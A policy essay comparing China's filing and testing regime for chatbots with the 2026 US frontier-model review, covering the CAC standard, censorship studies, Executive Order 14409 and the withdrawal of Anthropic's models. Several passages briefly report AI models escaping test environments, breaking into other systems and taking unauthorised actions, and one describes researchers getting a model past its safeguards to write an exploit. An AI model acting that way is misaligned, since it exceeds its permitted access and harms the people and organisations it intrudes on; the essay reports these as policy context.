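ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks after Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The CAC nevertheless began with a strict draft in April 2023, proposing that developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs.

No developer could have complied, because a language model learns from billions of pages that include novels, arguments and mistakes, and it produces likely text but cannot reliably check whether that text is true. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June, which strengthened their case.

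The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July and took effect on 15 August 2023. It required developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy rather than guarantee it. The planning agency signed second of seven bodies, after the CAC. In Chinese government, the order of signing shows influence over a policy.

The July text also covered much less. *平衡与发展* (段志超, 蔡克蒙 and 金今, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can develop a model without filing it, and a company can use one for its own office work. The lawyers expected the first exemption to be a great relief to developers and the second to reassure businesses that wanted to try AI internally.

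The exemptions made sense for rules about what chatbots tell the public, but they leave a gap for other dangers. If a Chinese company's unreleased model broke out of a test environment, as two of OpenAI's did in July 2026, the company would not have had to file the model first.

The law treats companies that serve the public as the producers of whatever their models write. When they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report it. Officials can inspect these companies and punish violations under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws.

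Private companies began enforcing China's rules before the measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by 解石坡 and 赵攀, also of Han Kun, quotes the store as saying that the apps lacked the permits required under the rules on deep synthesis. A regulator can reach many small developers at once if it can rely on the store that distributes their products.

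### Which products have to file

The measures require filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials interpret this broadly to include ordinary chatbots and image generators, so a start-up in Guangzhou that has trained its own chatbot would have to file to offer it to the Chinese public.

The start-up must complete two procedures with confusingly similar names. It first enters its algorithm in the register created in 2022, which is mostly a formality, and then files the generative AI service itself, which is much harder. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

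If the start-up had only connected its app to another company's filed model, it could have used a lighter procedure called registration, which is handled by local regulators and requires no safety assessment report. AppInChina, a firm that sells help with such applications, says in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that a company may lose that option if it changes a model's parameters or runs the model independently. The lighter procedure gives small companies a reason to build on an approved model instead of adapting an open-weight one.

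### The test a chatbot has to pass

The start-up first assesses itself. Officials used TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, as the benchmark until November 2025, when a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

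The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, or harm to other people's rights. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

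| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
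| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The start-up writes the questions itself. Its main question bank must hold at least 2,000, with 50 or more on each political or discrimination risk and 20 or more on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the rest. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the chatbot should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. It must update all three banks every month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly.

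The limit on refusals is the most unusual part of the test. The questions a chatbot should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported in 2024 that the CAC set the limit to stop chatbots from avoiding all political topics.

Suppose the start-up's chatbot gets these results:

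- In the hand check, 930 of 1,000 answers are free of the listed risks, or 93%. The software check finds 94%. Both pass.
- It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. This passes.
- It also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6%. This fails, because the limit is 15.

Failing one part means the chatbot's answers do not comply, so the engineers loosen its filter. They can let it answer only three more forbidden questions, because refusing 284 of 300 would put it below 95%. A chatbot can also fail by chance. One that wrongly refuses 4% of all acceptable questions is within the limit, but it would refuse 16 or more in about one in seven random samples of 300.

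### From the provincial office to the public

The company then applies to the government. The Guangzhou authorities' *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants, describes these stages:

1. The company obtains the form from the provincial internet regulator. It submits its safety assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords and test questions.
2. It supplies test accounts, some with its content filters switched on and others with them off. Officials can thus see whether the model itself behaves acceptably or depends on a filter to catch its mistakes.
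3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the chatbot. If the chatbot fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
4. The national CAC reviews the documents and the technology a second time. A successful applicant receives a filing number, and an unsuccessful one has to file again.

The official test is less transparent than the standard suggests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing in 2024. They described several rounds of testing and retraining, and procedures that differed between companies. Some said the CAC used outside agencies for the tests. The lawyers agreed that officials were mainly concerned with political and other content, though nobody outside had an official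 list of what the tests covered.

Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces a passage in which an employee of one AI company told a journalist that passing took "a bit of guessing and adjusting" and that the company had succeeded on its second try. Woo reports in the Wall Street Journal's *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help companies prepare.

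Experts have disagreed about whether filing is a licence. Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments. Sheehan concluded that officials treated filing as a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. The written rules refer to a 2022 procedure that let companies file up to ten working days after launch, but in practice officials required consent before launch. This makes filing a form of *de facto licensing*, in which companies need the government's consent although the written rules do not clearly require it.

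### After the launch

Once its chatbot is online, the start-up must display the filing number prominently. Under the standard, it must monitor conversations, accept complaints and test the chatbot again after important updates. Users must be able to stop the start-up from training on their conversations, preferably within four clicks of the main screen. The start-up must also tell users that it may suspend them if they repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material.

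Officials also keep checking companies. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. The CAC later reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

A company does not seem to need a new filing for every version of its model. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, although Chinese developers update their models often. Most updates probably rely on the company's own retests, which it has a strong incentive to finish quickly.

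### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026 a total of 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Singer and Sheehan give 64 filings for 2023 and 238 for 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025, which leaves 497 for the first ten months of 2026. The monthly average of new filings rose from about 20 in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and 50 in 2026.

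Foreign companies can file too. Apple had already filed its AI service and completed a further filing in November to cover tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Based on these figures, the filing requirement has not closed the market, but the pass rate is unknown because the CAC publishes only successes. A company that fails can keep trying or give up without the public knowing. One Chinese news outlet estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had filed. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

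The CAC does not publish an average waiting time. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial adviser, estimates that filing takes three to six months and registration two to three months. These are a vendor's estimates, but the company on its second try also said that the process "took months".

In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full checks to riskier models. In August of that year, the head of the CAC promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost. The later increase suggests officials became quicker, but more companies may also have applied.

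### The rules added since 2025

Since September 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated content a visible label, such as a notice on a video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata (information stored with the file). The hidden label helps platforms recognise ordinary AI content, but it does little against someone determined to deceive, because a screenshot usually loses the metadata. *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the CAC also acted against people who used AI to impersonate others.

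Rules on AI companions, which simulate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users, took effect in July 2026. A companion may not simulate romance with a child. It must remind users to take a break after two hours of conversation, and companies may not clone a real person without the person's consent, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : la Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations* (2026). Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC identified one as a human-like companion.

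In May 2026 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published ethics guidelines for AI applications. They recommend human control at key stages and warn users against replacing real relationships with AI. Companies are not legally required to follow the guidelines. Their text calls them a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in Beijing.

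The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued broader economic guidelines in October 2026, with 19 measures in five areas. The guidelines call for full implementation of the AI Plus adoption programme and for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Xi Jinping had asked for such systems in July, along with new laws, and had said that AI must remain under human control. The guidelines set out what ministries should work on, but they will probably affect an AI company only when a ministry turns them into a rule, a budget or a standard.

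| Document | Date | Legal force | How officials enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding | Filing, inspections and penalties under other laws |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Binding | Supervision by the four agencies that issued them |
| Test standard GB/T 45654 | In force November 2025 | Formally voluntary | Supports the assessment of filings |
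| Ethics guidelines | May 2026 | Not binding | No penalties of their own |
| Companion measures | In force July 2026 | Binding | Supervision by the CAC and other agencies, with filing for public services |
| Party and State Council guidelines | October 2026 | Political instructions to officials | Later rules, budgets and standards |

Even lawyers can find these categories hard to apply. Morrison Foerster lists the labelling measures among non-mandatory standards, but four government agencies issued them, and Singer and Sheehan describe them as requirements.

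China still has no general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council planned to send a draft to the national legislature, and several people expected a first version in late 2024, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Singer and Sheehan report that the government delayed the plan and chose to add to its existing rules instead. A general law could define which models need approval before launch and give companies a clearer right to challenge a refusal. But it could also lock in today's assumptions for years, which is one reason to prefer rules that ministries can revise.

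### Whether Beijing tightens when it feels strong

The events of 2023 support Singer and Sheehan's theory. Chinese leaders feared falling behind, and the CAC gave up demands it had made only three months earlier. Some events of 2025 also fit. After DeepSeek's success, officials in its home province reportedly screened its potential investors and told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and some employees handed in their passports. DeepSeek's May 2025 update also gave a more guarded answer to a politically sensitive question than the previous version did, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

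The four periods don't match the timing of events exactly. The CAC published its draft rules, which were impossible to meet, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, when Chinese leaders should have been most anxious to help their companies. The text changed only after scholars and businesses objected. Fear of falling behind may explain why officials listened to the objections, but it doesn't explain why they proposed such rules.

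Economic growth doesn't fit Singer and Sheehan's account neatly either. They write that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions, but by their own figures the economy grew faster in the permissive first period than in 2020, when the crackdown began. The government may also have had reasons for the crackdown that had little to do with AI. It banned profits from tutoring, for example, which confidence in facial recognition hardly explains.

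Since 2025 Beijing has added duties to label AI content and new rules for AI companions, but it has also made it easier for services to enter the market, and far more now complete filing each month. Singer and Sheehan offer a plausible reason for the easier entry, which is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark spreads less easily than it would on social media.

Zhang gives a different explanation in the DigiChina collection. China's current Five-Year Plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and intervene quickly once a specific risk becomes visible. This better explains the companion rules, which address emotional dependence in one kind of product. But it fits the April 2023 draft poorly, because the CAC wrote that draft before Chinese chatbots had many users.

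Four periods are too few to show whether confidence or visible harm drives Beijing's policy, especially if observers infer its confidence partly from how strict it is. The next major Chinese success would be a better test. If confidence drives policy, officials should tighten rules for many unrelated products soon afterwards, whereas rules driven by visible harm should follow accidents and scandals and apply mainly to the products involved. For now, a company would do better to watch for complaints about its own kind of product than to guess how confident the leadership is.

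### The cost in censorship

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu measured how often Chinese models withhold political information. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. Many of the questions covered subjects the Chinese government was known to censor, such as protests and dissidents.

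When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. A false answer can do more damage than a refusal because the user may not realise that anything is missing.

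Censorship has already thinned out Chinese training data, which could explain some of the difference. To test this, Pan and Xu asked most of the models the same questions in English. Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect.

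Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study does not prove that the measures caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and the questions were much more political than those most people ask day to day. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies were following the rules.

Vague wording in the rules probably makes the censorship worse. Engineers cannot calculate whether a sentence harms the national image, and a company that guesses wrong may lose months, so blocking too much is safer. The 5% limit on refusals restrains overblocking only for questions the company itself has classed as acceptable.

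### Delay, known procedures and early warning

Three to six months is a long wait in an industry where the best Chinese open-weight model was recently about three months behind the best public closed ones. But the wait applies to launching a service in China, and in the meantime a company can continue its research, sell abroad or supply some business customers. Bit Wise suggests that filing may push developers towards those markets. Small companies suffer most, because writing thousands of questions costs about the same for a chatbot with few users as for one with 100 million.

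In return, developers can learn the pass marks and run the checks before they apply. Customers can look up whether a service has filed. The standard's value depends on whether companies can see it in time and follow it. Officials issued it in April 2025 but did not put it online until the end of June, four months before it took effect. CSET (2025) says the standards body has become less open and doubts that companies racing to release models will follow all its guidance.

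The rules give consumers some protections unrelated to politics. Users can complain, keep their conversations out of training data and see which model an app uses, and parents can limit their children's use. It is harder to tell whether companies honour these duties, because the public record consists mostly of the CAC's own announcements.

Filing works least well as an early warning of dangerous abilities. Officials learn who runs each public service and get test accounts and a contact in case the service causes trouble. But the 31 risks concern the content of training data and answers. None specifically covers a model that can break into computer networks or evade its developer's control, and models under development are exempt. The monitoring and emergency systems in the October guidelines could fill that gap if officials extended them to unreleased models.

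Another government could adopt the procedure without the censorship by keeping the sampling, the pass marks and the limit on needless refusals, and replacing the political questions with tests for fraud, dangerous advice and hacking. It would improve on the Chinese version by also giving written reasons for each rejection, setting a deadline for decisions and publishing the number of failed applications.

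## How the United States steers and restrains AI developers

No federal law requires an American company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of one of its own models at officials' request. American developers of the most capable models face a classified test and an unpublished procedure, whereas China publishes the pass marks for chatbots in a national standard.

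### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied mainly on reporting requirements. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. The order also told officials to write similar rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models. Neither requirement let officials stop a release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls both requirements small compared with what came later.

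Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Some testing continued because companies agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026.

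By then the administration had become worried about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. The legal news site Mondaq attributes the change in policy to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trump planned to sign a new order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Officials had wanted 90 days of early access to new models, but the final order gave them 30.

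### What the order of June 2026 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, decides which models qualify. The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can:

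1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems.

News reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary, points out that the 30 days come before the partners get the model. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

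The order also created a security clearinghouse, in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure share work on software flaws. It coordinates who scans which software, confirms the flaws and decides which to fix first. Without it, five companies might use their models to scan the same hospital software and all report the same flaw to its maintainers, while other software goes unchecked.

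| Body | Main role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered, and helps design the tests and the framework |
| Treasury | Forms the clearinghouse, and helps design the tests and the framework |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Directs the defence of civilian federal systems, and helps design the tests and the framework |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises the other bodies |
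| Commerce | Advises on the framework through its standards institute |

Commerce has only an advisory role, although its centre had been testing models for two years. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon is not covered unless it is also good at breaking into computers. The order does not specify what officials may do if they find a serious danger during the 30 days.

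One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a promise not to block models, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control. The order's wording therefore did not rule out the Commerce Department's action ten days later, though the action contradicted the order's spirit. The Center for American Progress calls the action a stark contradiction of the order.

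### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

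Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.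 Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could write the exploit that the method had produced. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is an interested party, but anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test. The results are strong evidence that this method added little danger. They don't show that Fable's safeguards would have held against a better method, and officials may not have known about them on 12 June.

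### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two powers cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

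Lawyers have raised three main objections:

- A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model's parameters. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.
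- The regulation on military intelligence concerns certain countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including a Canadian engineer working in California. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the choice of regulation odd.
- The law on emerging technologies provides for consultation between agencies and notice to the public. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked whether the department had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that no review by other agencies had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

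Rozenshtein, a law professor, still considers the government's theory plausible. A model's parameters are a kind of technology, and export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled product. Instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. But he finds it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order soon afterwards, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In that case, the department could use the same legal theory again even though no judge has approved it.

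### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both Mythos and Fable, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so its reported praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government's case.

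Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its engineers, a share of its computing power and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this continued older work, but officials ended the dispute with much better access than the voluntary order had given them, and other developers could see what had happened to a company that disagreed with the government.

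### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's were offline. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

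Until then, some observers had thought that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the news about OpenAI as an answer to those observers. But the government treated the two companies differently. It sent OpenAI a request before its launch and let the company sell to approved customers while it waited, whereas it sent Anthropic an order after its launch and threatened prosecution. Sacks would say that Anthropic brought this on itself by refusing an earlier request. If he is right, a company that declines such a request should expect an order.

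### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. It decided not to publish the framework, although the June order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was not secret (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Other officials said the framework would keep changing as the technology developed (The Daily Signal, *SCOOP*, 2026).

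Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- It leaves out open-weight models and places no restrictions on those already released.
- During the 30-day review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access.
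- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Being excluded could also help these companies, because they would have no review to wait for. The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

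It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to fail on purpose. There is little reason to hide the deadline, the choice of reviewers or the way a company can challenge a decision, because publishing those terms would hardly help a hostile government attack a power station. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the same distinction to The Daily Signal.

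In August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration was still refusing to release information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). As of October, it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share a model with foreign governments during the review (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An American company that has promised British testers early access could therefore have to satisfy both governments without any public text that reconciles their requirements.

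### The Super Intelligence Force and the cryptography request

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A task force has no power over companies beyond what its member agencies already have, but Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy. An earlier order had already let the NSA decide which models to cover. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills in Congress, told Nolan that this work belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

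Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays an early December report by the New York Times that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in encryption, which the companies had reported to the government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

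This request went further than the June order, which concerns the weeks before a release. The NSA wanted to influence what companies investigate in their laboratories. The agency has good reasons for concern, because banks and governments need years to replace a broken encryption system, and nobody can take back a published attack. It also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes and may benefit from a weakness that everyone else would want repaired.

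The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slower research, because discoveries will not stay within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). A pause could still be useful if it gave organisations time to replace weak systems before others found the same flaws. If the next group of developers were six months behind, for example, the pause would give organisations at most six extra months, which would help little unless they sped up the replacement work.

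### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both left and right say the United States now has de facto licensing for frontier models. Adam Thierer of the libertarian-leaning R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more burdensome than Biden's policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order established involuntary licensing from the start. Conner wrote both the Lawfare survey and the Center for American Progress article, so they count as one opinion.

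The America First Policy Institute, which also backed the government against Anthropic in the Pentagon case, defends the order as standardising something companies already did. OpenAI, for example, had a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to models that are good at hacking. A shared procedure lets the government learn about new abilities sooner and protect hospitals, banks and power companies before attackers get the same tools.

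AI models have caused other incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got into another company's systems during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These incidents all happened during testing, and the Hugging Face case involved an unreleased model, so a government review that begins when a model is almost ready for sale would come too late to prevent that kind of accident. Such a review is better suited to stopping criminals from misusing a model after its release.

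Defenders can also point to the need for speed. An ordinary regulation takes months of notice and comment, while a skilled attacker might use a new method within days. This is a good argument for a fast emergency power, but a weak one for leaving out written reasons, an expiry date and a prompt hearing, since officials can provide all of these after the model is offline.

The critics' case on legal authority is strongest against the June letter. A voluntary review needs no special statute unless officials punish companies for staying out. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies that need export licences, federal land and defence contracts have reason to want that.

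Critics also object to unequal treatment. When the Commerce Department acted, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Conner warns that a president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give one political party early access as a "trusted partner". There is no evidence that this has happened, but because the criteria are secret, it would be hard for a company to prove favouritism or for honest officials to disprove it. Just Security's commentary adds that the largest developers may like the arrangement because they, unlike smaller competitors, help to design the framework.

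The effect on sales is harder to measure. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, but its older models stayed online, so the withdrawal put only part of that revenue at risk. Losing customers' trust could cost the company more. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions may help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A German manufacturer that built Fable into its software learned that Washington could cut off its access overnight, which cannot happen with a Chinese open-weight model running on the manufacturer's own servers.

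The evidence supports the term "de facto licensing" for the summer of 2026, when OpenAI waited for the government's consent before a full launch. The evidence is weaker for the months since, because the public does not know which companies have submitted models or what happened to those that did not. The clearest test would be whether the government acted against a developer that released a covered model without a review. If it did nothing, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

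### What a 30-day hold costs

Raschka estimates that the best closed models were about three months ahead of the best open-weight ones in December. A 30-day hold could use up about a third of that lead, depending on what the developer's engineers do during the review.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and its open-weight rivals follow 90 days behind, whatever the developer does. Suppose also that the government holds each model for 30 days. The table shows how many days late each model reaches the public.

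| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the next model continues during reviews | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Work runs at half speed during reviews | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Work stops during reviews | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |

If the developer keeps working during each review, its public lead falls from 90 days to 60 and stays there. It still finishes every model on the original date, so it would be wrong to say that the country has lost a third of its lead in the technology when only the launches are later. If work stops during each review, every later model is delayed too. The lead is gone by the third model, and rivals are a month ahead by the fourth.

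A third is also too high for other reasons. Thirty days is the maximum, and OpenAI waited only 12 days for GPT-5.6. Some of the review can overlap with the developer's own safety tests. A hold also delays rivals that train on a closed model's answers, because they cannot start until they have access to it. Epoch AI put the lead in hacking, the ability the order covers, at six to seven months, and 30 days is about a sixth of that or less. Raschka compared models that the public could already use, so his three months would already include any delay from the government holding back the closed ones.

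A third would be about right, or too low, if the review also slowed research. The reported limit on employees' access could do that, because the people building the next model would be unable to use the best existing one for a month. The wait could also exceed 30 days, because trusted partners' period of exclusive access comes afterwards. Even if research continues as before, the developer loses a month of sales when its model has the fewest competitors.

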